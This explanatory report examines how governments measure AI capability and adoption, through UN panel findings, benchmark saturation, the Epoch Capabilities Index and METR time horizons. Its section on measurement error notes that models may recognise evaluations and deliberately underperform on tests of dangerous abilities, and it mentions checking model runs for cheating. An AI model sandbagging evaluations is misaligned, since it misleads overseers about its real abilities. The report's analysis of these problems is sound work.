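# How accurately governments can track the current state of AI capabilities and adoption

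## What it means to know where AI stands

A current-state assessment is a dated statement of what artificial intelligence can do and how much people and organisations use it. Governments rely on these assessments when they write safety rules, plan for changes in the job market or decide how much computing power to buy. The current state of AI is harder to describe than that of most technologies. A ministry can use a register to count the electric cars on the road, but AI has no register, its abilities change from month to month, and its makers know more about them than anyone else.

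In July 2026, the UN-appointed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first work, the *Preliminary Report*, which gives a prominent place to what the panel calls the evidence dilemma. The panel argues that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that this evidence may become clear only after the chance to use it has passed. A government can decide now on thin evidence, or wait and perhaps miss the moment to intervene.

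In *AI explained*, an article for the UN's news service, Dickinson describes a slightly different problem, which is that the technology may already have moved on by the time enough data exist. Governments may still have the opportunity to act, but their evidence describes systems that nobody uses any more, whereas in the panel's version the evidence is sound but the opportunity has passed. More frequent measurement would do much to keep the evidence current, but it would help less with acting in time, because some harms give little measurable sign before they happen.

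The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the best models scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, in 2023 and around 95% by the first half of 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The ability to check these systems has not kept up. Companies largely design the safety tests that they must pass, and most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow developments. The panel still considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

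### From a model to an economy

People who disagree about where AI stands are often measuring different things. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separates these into stages that run from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. One of its cases, eye screening in India, shows how large the gaps between stages can be.

People with diabetes can lose their sight to diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that doctors can treat if they catch it early. The technology is a program that examines a photograph of the retina and flags signs of disease. Testers measure its accuracy by running it on photographs that specialists have already graded and counting the mistakes. Access depends on which clinics have a suitable camera, a connection and permission to run the software. Governments could measure access with an inventory of clinics, but the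 panel stresses that access creates no economic value by itself.

Adoption starts when a clinic builds the program into its working day, so that a nurse takes the photograph and somebody acts on the result. This takes money and effort, because staff need training and procedures have to change. Measuring adoption requires records of use or answers from the clinics, because an inventory of cameras does not show whether clinics have adopted the program. Diffusion is the spread of adoption from the first clinics to others. It is usually uneven, so measuring it requires a sample that includes poor rural districts as well as the teaching hospitals that tend to adopt first.

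The outcome is the number of patients who keep their sight. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India, and the panel credits the work with saving thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness. The number saved is an estimate of the program's effect, which is harder to establish than its use because it depends on what would have happened without the program. The outcome also depended on an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. In a district with no eye doctors, an equally accurate program would identify at-risk patients, but nobody would treat them.

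Worldwide figures also show a gap between internet access and AI use. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites the panel's November brief, which found that about 24% of the world's population was still offline in 2026. Roughly three-quarters therefore had at least the basic means of reaching an AI service. Yet between April and June, only 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South used generative AI. Treating internet access as a proxy for adoption would overstate adoption by a factor of two or more.

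Evidence also tends to arrive in the order of the chain. Testers can examine a new model within days, while its effect on an economy may take years to appear. Electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around electric motors. A government that judged electricity by productivity statistics alone would have concluded for a long time that little was changing. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the panel described economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their date, as uncertain. Very large changes could still be happening at the start of the chain despite that uncertainty.

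### Level, rate and forecast

At every link, one can ask about the level (how things stand today), the rate (how fast they are changing) and the forecast (where they will be later). A single paragraph about AI often moves between these questions. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a rate when it cites a study of software tasks, which found that the length of task leading systems could manage was doubling every four to seven months. The panel then forecasts that, if that rate continues, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) will soon complete work that takes human programmers days or weeks. Neither statement gives the level, which would be a number of hours on a stated date.

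The arithmetic that connects them is short:

future level = present level × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

Starting from the same level today, task length would grow about 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two if it doubles every seven months, the slow end of the panel's range. If it doubles every four months, the fast end, it would grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. An error in the estimate of today's level has a constant effect on projected dates. If an assessment puts the level at half its true value, every projected date is too late by one doubling time, or four to seven months, no matter how far ahead it is. The current level therefore matters most for decisions about this year, but the growth rate soon matters more when decisions concern the year after next.

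The formula also assumes that the trend will hold, which no measurement of the present can establish. In this case it did, and the panel's forecast of "days" came true in less than five months. METR, the research group behind the task-length measurements, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models can now complete tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time.

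Knowing exactly where AI stands today would do little to settle disagreement about its economic effects. The forecasts the panel collected range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output under full automation. In one large survey of economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters, most of the disagreement remained even when respondents assumed the same progress in AI, because they differed over how labour markets would absorb it.

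### Five kinds of error

An assessment can overstate or understate the state of AI at the time it is made. Models score too high when their training data included the answers to the test. They can also score too low because the testers gave them poor instructions or too few tools, or because they recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The panel is particularly worried about deliberate underperformance in tests of dangerous abilities.

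An estimate of the rate of progress can be wrong even if each measurement behind it is right. The estimate depends heavily on which months the analyst chooses. In the panel's chart of METR's results, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every 6.6 months in the earlier period and every 4.6 months from October 2024, so an average across the whole period would understate the recent pace. Test scores also distort the rate when models get close to the maximum. If a model scores 95% on GPQA Diamond, its successor can gain at most five points, however much better it is.

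Missing coverage means that systems, people or countries are absent from the data. Research on AI's economic effects comes mostly from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and the panel cautions that policy based on it may not work in the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Developers can't see how people use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the most serious case, in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed. The paper therefore recommends that governments follow progress abroad as well as at home. Such gaps are hard to notice from the data itself. A small survey's wide margin of error shows that its results are uncertain, but a table of public models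 gives no sign that a company has kept a model private.

Poor validity is a different failure, in which the data exist but measure the wrong thing. An eye-screening program may be highly accurate on sharp hospital photographs but poor on blurred ones from a village clinic. Testing it on more hospital photographs would make the accuracy figure more precise but no more useful for judging how the program would perform in the clinic. *The Closing Window* argues that benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, often fail to capture important capabilities. Measures of national strength are similarly limited. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of the panel's November brief, points out that counts of computing power, models and trained staff leave out whether a country has the expertise and institutions to use them. Counts of layoffs that employers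 attribute to AI partly reflect what employers find convenient to announce. For capability, the panel recommends testing the deployed system as a whole, with its tools, setting and users, rather than the model alone.

The remaining error is age, the time between an assessment's newest evidence and its use. The panel published in July 2026 with benchmark data that ended in the spring. Its estimate that task length doubles every four to seven months was out of date by November, when METR put the figure at about 3.6 months. If task length doubles every four months, a measurement that was exactly right eight months ago is now too low by a factor of four.

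### Who produces assessments

The UN panel has the widest membership of the bodies that do this work. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that sets its mandate, provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first two are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of Canada, and Maria Ressa, of the Philippines. The panel synthesises existing research in a yearly report, with shorter briefs as it sees fit, and is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, so its publications will not cover military uses.

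The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the Trump administration later objected to how Secretary-General António Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, calling the selection nontransparent, the Inquirer reported. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Tony Oweke questions the panel's independence, because governments wanted it free of influence from technology companies, yet four members hold their main posts at large American ones. He also notes that the panel's yearly schedule, much faster than that of the UN's climate panel, leaves less time for review.

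Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. An advisory panel from 30 countries oversaw the work, along with representatives of the European Union and the UN, according to the interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024). The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, a narrower subject than the UN panel's. Stanford University's AI Index gathers statistics on the field every year, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects data on policies, incidents and markets. National testing institutes examine models directly, and statistics offices survey firms and households. Private research groups such as METR and Epoch AI, which tracks benchmarks and computing power, supply many of the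 measurements of capability.

Most of the international reports contain no original testing. The UN panel relies on Epoch AI and METR for its account of capabilities, and on the AI Index for its account of who builds models. If two reports agree because both used the same chart, their agreement is not further evidence that the chart is right.

### The early case for state monitoring

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), written before any of the international reports existed, argued that states should do much of this measuring themselves. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI developer. They observed that governments already used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but for AI mostly convened experts, which they considered too slow and too haphazard. They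 distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement so that changes become visible. They wanted the core of the work done inside government, partly to address the questions policymakers actually had and partly to build up skilled staff. They feared that a measurement body would end up with no connection to the people who make decisions.

Whittlestone and Clark suggested eight pilot projects, several of which now exist in some form, often outside national governments. One was to monitor concrete harms. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology now keep incident databases, and EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Another was to find out who controls the key inputs to AI. Independent researchers now estimate that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known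 AI clusters. National testing institutes do something close to a third project, which was to assess AI capabilities in fields that matter to policy. There has been less progress in tracking the use of AI for particular economic tasks. Developers release some anonymised summaries of how people use their products, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no common standard for these summaries, and it wants national statistical systems updated before anyone expects good figures on economic effects.

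Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, and private interests would fund measurement to suit themselves. The panel's finding that companies largely design their own safety evaluations fits that prediction well.

Under the 2021 proposal, governments would study what was commercially available and seek only information an ordinary customer could get, apart from some confidential exchange about security threats. This was reasonable when the field published much of its research. *The Closing Window*, five years later, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and legal protection for employees who speak out. By then, leading developers had begun to withhold some of their most capable models from general release, so governments could not test those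 models as ordinary customers.

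## Measuring what public models can do

Outsiders need no more than an account to test a publicly released model. They run it on a benchmark and count how many tasks it gets right. Most published figures on AI capability come from these tests, and each figure depends on several choices that the final percentage does not show.

### From tasks to a score

The designers of a benchmark first choose its tasks. MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, asks multiple-choice questions about subjects such as history, genetics and international law, and a model that guesses at random scores 25%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a trade-off in choosing how hard the questions should be. A test whose questions are all about equally hard is precise for models near that level and nearly useless for the rest. Varying the difficulty widely makes the test cover more models, but leaves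 few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

The designers also choose a scoring rule. They can grade multiple-choice answers with an answer key and code by running it. They must also decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and attempts are independent. It scores 30% if graded on a single attempt, but 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if one success in five attempts is enough. The single-attempt score is more relevant to a user who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. For a hacker who can keep trying until something works, the five-attempt score is more relevant. A table that mixes the two rules cannot be used to compare models.

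Testers then choose the prompt, the tools and the computing budget, which together make up the elicitation. Mistakes here usually lower the score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model at the time, run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set too low a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Human testers can make the same mistake, and a reader who sees only the score cannot detect it. If a model has not seen the answers beforehand, its score is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of its best performance.

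Testers must also decide which models to run. Epoch AI prioritizes leading releases from the main developers, and tests the chat version of each model rather than the base model it is built on. Other groups choose differently. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that one benchmark may have several leaderboards with different set-ups and scoring criteria, and that many of them omit new models.

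The last step is to report how far chance could have moved the score. If a model scores s on a test of n questions, the standard error is roughly:

√(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of four percentage points, so its true success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 1,000 questions, the range would narrow to about 77.5–82.5%. A rival that gets 88 of the same 100 right is not clearly better, because chance could produce a gap of ten points between two equally good models. Analysts can narrow this uncertainty by comparing the two models question by question, but they need the individual answers as well as the totals.

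### Saturation

Even a well-run test stops being useful once the best models approach the top score. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) shows how this happened to MMLU. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. From 2024 the leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, so close together that the differences could be noise, and developers eventually stopped reporting the results.

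FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, went through the cycle much faster. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so a single release reached or nearly reached the maximum score on three tests. Tier 4 can still show that a model is weaker than the leaders, but it can no longer rank the leaders or measure how far their abilities exceed it.

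Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common benchmark saturation is. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers had published up to November 2025, added widely cited ones from the research literature, and narrowed these to 60 text-only tests with usable leaderboards. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest possible score. If the scores are similar but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better kind of model may separate the scores again.

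Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

noise = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

saturation = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) ÷ noise]²)

The index approaches 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with the noise. On a test of 400 questions with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 85%, the index is 0.79. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 and above as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 that reached 0.9.

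The count of 29 depends heavily on the formula. The researchers divided by √n, rather than n as ordinary statistics would, to keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results. Dividing by n lowers the index in the example from 0.79 to 0.01. When they tried this on the real data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92). The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence that about half are saturated. The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

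Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula takes noise into account and larger tests have less of it. Tests written by experts, such as ARC-AGI, were less saturated than others of similar age. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on a later version, ARC-AGI-3, suggests that expert design delays saturation but does not prevent it.

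### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Contamination is the presence of test answers in a model's training data. It happens because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include public benchmarks and discussions of how to solve them. The model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret is the obvious defence against models learning the answers in advance. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private, too few to support a firm conclusion. Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy works, because models can reach top scores on a secret test by becoming good at the task, and those scores are valid.

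Errors in the test itself usually make models look worse. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain mistakes, by Lee's account, so a model that scored much above 93% would probably have learned the answer key, mistakes included. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath's four tiers, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, and scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The corrections explain little of the rise on Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%, which spans this revision. If errors had made 42% of the tier unsolvable, a model that scored 5% would have scored about 9% on a corrected version.

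SWE-bench Verified suffered from both contamination and faulty tests. The benchmark gives a model real problems from public software projects and runs automatic tests on the code it writes. For some time it was the standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, said it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues describe two kinds of faulty test. Some were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing a correct solution, while others were too wide and checked for things the task did not require.

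The two faults make each other worse. As models solve the sound tasks, a larger share of the unsolved tasks are ones where a correct solution fails. A model is most likely to pass those if it has memorized the original programmers' fix. Near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

Problems like these are common. Two-thirds of the benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample had documented quality issues. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a series of audits that Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Later that month Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on eight more benchmarks. The reviewers verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

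### Joining tests on one scale

Because benchmarks saturate, no single one covers both an old model and a new one well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many tests together. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, which Google DeepMind funded, starts from a simple idea. A model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, except that a test which is much too hard gives 0% and one which is much too easy gives 100%. An S-shaped curve, the logistic function σ, captures this without the sharp corners:

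expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around the point where C equals D and the expected score is 50%.

Suppose that testers have given model A only an old test, on which it scored 73%, and model B only a new test, on which it scored 50%. The old test has a difficulty of 140, the new one has a difficulty of 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. Solving the formula for C puts A at about 150 and B at 160, so B is the stronger model despite its lower score. The formula also fills in the tests that neither model took:

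| Model | Capability (C) | Old test (D = 140) | New test (D = 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 73% | 27% (predicted) |
| B | 160 | 88% (predicted) | 50% |

The difficulties are estimated from models that took both tests. If a third model scored 88% on the old test and 50% on the new one, the new test must be 20 points harder. Without a model that took both, the two difficulties couldn't be compared. In practice, Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once and publishes a 90% range for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before a model enters the index, since scores near the extremes reveal little about its capability.

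The gap in points between two models predicts how their test scores will differ. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success by e^α, where α is the test's slope, so the same gap has different effects on different tests. A ten-point lead multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML (slope 0.08), one of the 41, and by about eight on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150, so a model with 160 points is not 7% more capable than one with 150.

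Scores can also change after publication, even if the model doesn't, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive. Jaeho Lee gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by October 23 Mantell and Stewart reported 166. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates a change in the statistical method to November 4, and a week later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. An official who subtracts the October score from the November one may be measuring revisions to the index as well as improvement in the models. Taking both scores from the same edition of the index avoids this.

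### Whether the points mean anything

Some critics accept that a scale like the ECI can rank models but deny that it has a meaningful unit. The step from 150 to 160 equals the step from 160 to 170 only because the formula treats them as equal. The formula assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched, and a somewhat different curve might fit the data about as well while changing the distances between models. Designers also write new benchmarks to separate current models, so a steady climb in the index could partly reflect how they choose their questions. On this view, the ECI cannot establish that AI is progressing steadily or speeding up, because both claims require comparing distances on the scale.

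Epoch AI concedes much of this. It calls the scale arbitrary and compares it to Elo ratings in chess, which also have no maximum. But it can reply that many decisions need only the order of the models. For example, Mantell and Stewart reported that in October 2026 the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A government that wants to know how long it has before anyone can download today's hacking abilities can use that figure directly. The lag is measured in months, and stretching the scale between the models would not change it. The objection does hold against claims that progress is accelerating, which is one reason to measure progress in units that exist outside the tests, such as hours of human work.

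A single score for many abilities can mislead even when it is used only to rank models. In Jaeho Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A ministry worried about AI-written software would have picked the wrong leader from the overall index. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an essay that also places humans on the scale, replaces the single axis with four because some tests are trivial for people but difficult for models, and no single difficulty figure can fit both groups. Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field, so a government concerned about one dangerous skill should not be reassured by a low ECI score.

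### Levels of human ability

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators are meant to describe in words what AI could do in an office or a classroom, which a minister cannot tell from a score of 166. More than 50 experts worked on them for five years, according to the OECD. They cover nine human abilities, from language, creativity and dealing with other people to eyesight and handling objects. Each ability has a five-level scale, with the hardest capabilities for AI at the top, and a short description of what a system at each level can do accurately and consistently. Experts judge from published research which level current AI has reached.

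This makes a level much easier to interpret than a number of points, and requiring consistency is a stricter test than an average score, which a model can raise while still failing often. However, a five-level scale shows no change until AI moves from one level to the next, and convening a panel of experts takes longer than running a benchmark.

The OECD published the indicators as a beta version on June 3, 2025. The accompanying technical report includes responses to peer reviewers and a draft indicator of consciousness that the beta left out. The OECD promised a first full version once it had feedback and a systematic procedure for updates. Its 2026 *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still used the beta label and listed keeping the indicators up to date as one of the project's two priorities for the year.

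*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) matched the indicators to the requirements of different occupations. Office and administrative support came closest to what AI can do, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* (May 2026). The beta ratings predate GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and now scores 24 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Unless the OECD updated the ratings for the exposure measure, the measure probably understates how much of each job current systems could handle.

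### Benchmarks and real work

A benchmark can be free of errors and leaks and still be a poor guide to a model's usefulness. Timothy B. Lee points out that most tests consist of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while tasks at work depend on other people and on goals that change. Hong and colleagues add that designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI rather than human performance.

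In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the criteria it uses for its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, which Hong and colleagues still consider a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

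The second round of tests, in November, included newer models but led to the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, which included the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

The result is weaker evidence about office work in general than it may appear. Epoch AI is one small research group that set and graded the tasks itself. Before the October round, it also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably on most first attempts. If a test drops each task once AI masters it, the test will keep showing that AI has mastered none of its tasks, even as people do a shrinking share of the job.

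The comparison between models does not have this weakness, since they all faced the same tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the ECI, but on the tasks from Epoch AI's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. A ministry choosing between them by ECI score would have had no reason to prefer either.

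## Measuring the rate of progress by the length of tasks

METR measures the ability of AI models by their time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Benchmark percentages stop rising once a test is saturated, and the size of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is arbitrary. An hour of a programmer's work is a more familiar unit, and the time horizon has no upper limit, so analysts can follow it through many generations of models and calculate how fast it grows.

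### From task times to a trend line

METR begins by timing people on tasks that come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians, reanalysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They put the typical number of attempts at about four per task.

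METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.3 hours. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that using ordinary averages would make the recorded times about 25% longer.

The models then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which specifies six independent runs per task. In each run the model has tools and works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

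From these passes and failures METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function that also underlies the Epoch index, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that best match the model's record. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

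Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and draws a straight line through the points. The line's slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the steady growth is an empirical finding rather than a result of the formula.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. People often take it to mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, but models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third,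 failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped with only some of its failures.

### One model at two success rates

When METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. In March it found that a software mistake had made all the fitted curves too shallow. METR's note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) gives a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, and its results imply an 80% horizon of about one hour and ten minutes.

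Both figures come from a single curve. Setting the chance of success to 80% and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.39 ÷ β)

With h at 12 hours and β at about 0.41, the 80% time horizon for Opus 4.6 is close to 70 minutes. On the same curve, the model would complete 91% of 15-minute tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because its success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer, raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon to about a tenth.

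The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure does. If a programmer can discard bad code after a quick test, a tool that works half the time may be well worth using. METR notes that some work would be worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. It can't measure horizons at 99%, because that would take around 300 varied tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to which tasks an office could let AI do unsupervised, and even the 80% figure is too lenient for many of them.

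Fitting one curve to easy and hard tasks together also means that doing better on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

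### How the estimated rate has changed

METR published its first estimate in March 2025, when the horizon of leading models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time then depended on both the tasks and the starting year:

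| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. The doubling time since 2023 was about a fifth shorter on the revised tasks, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their estimated horizons and GPT-5 gained 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The choice of starting year affected the doubling time more than the revision of the tasks did. An official could have quoted a doubling time of anywhere from three to six and a half months from the revised suite alone.

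The next major revision came on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It used new and much longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Those two levels give a slightly slower rate than one doubling every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27), which over 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the task length would have reached 47 hours.

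The two rates can differ because a trend line uses all the leading models in its period, whereas the 4.2-month figure uses only the first and last. Those two models were also measured on different sets of tasks. If progress sped up during the 20 months, a line through recent models would be steeper than the average for the whole period. Measurement error alone could also account for the difference. Working back from 27 hours at the faster rate gives a starting level of 34 minutes, which falls within METR's 95% interval of 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025.

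For the same reasons, the increase from 89 days (2.9 months) in January to 3.6 months in November is not evidence of a slowdown. An analyst testing for a slowdown would have to run old and new models on the same tasks and compare periods of equal length.

Planning depends heavily on the rate. In its January note, METR still stood by an extrapolation of the original trend, in which AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in 2030. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, AI would reach that level in September 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and by the middle of 2028 even if it doubled at the old rate of every seven months.

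### How large the errors are

METR's published intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. The larger suite raised the estimate to five hours and 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between about three and 12 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because every model faces the same tasks and an unusually hard selection lowers all their scores. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

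The intervals leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The January suite had 31 tasks that METR expected to take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times across the whole suite came from expert judgement. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, since overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest.

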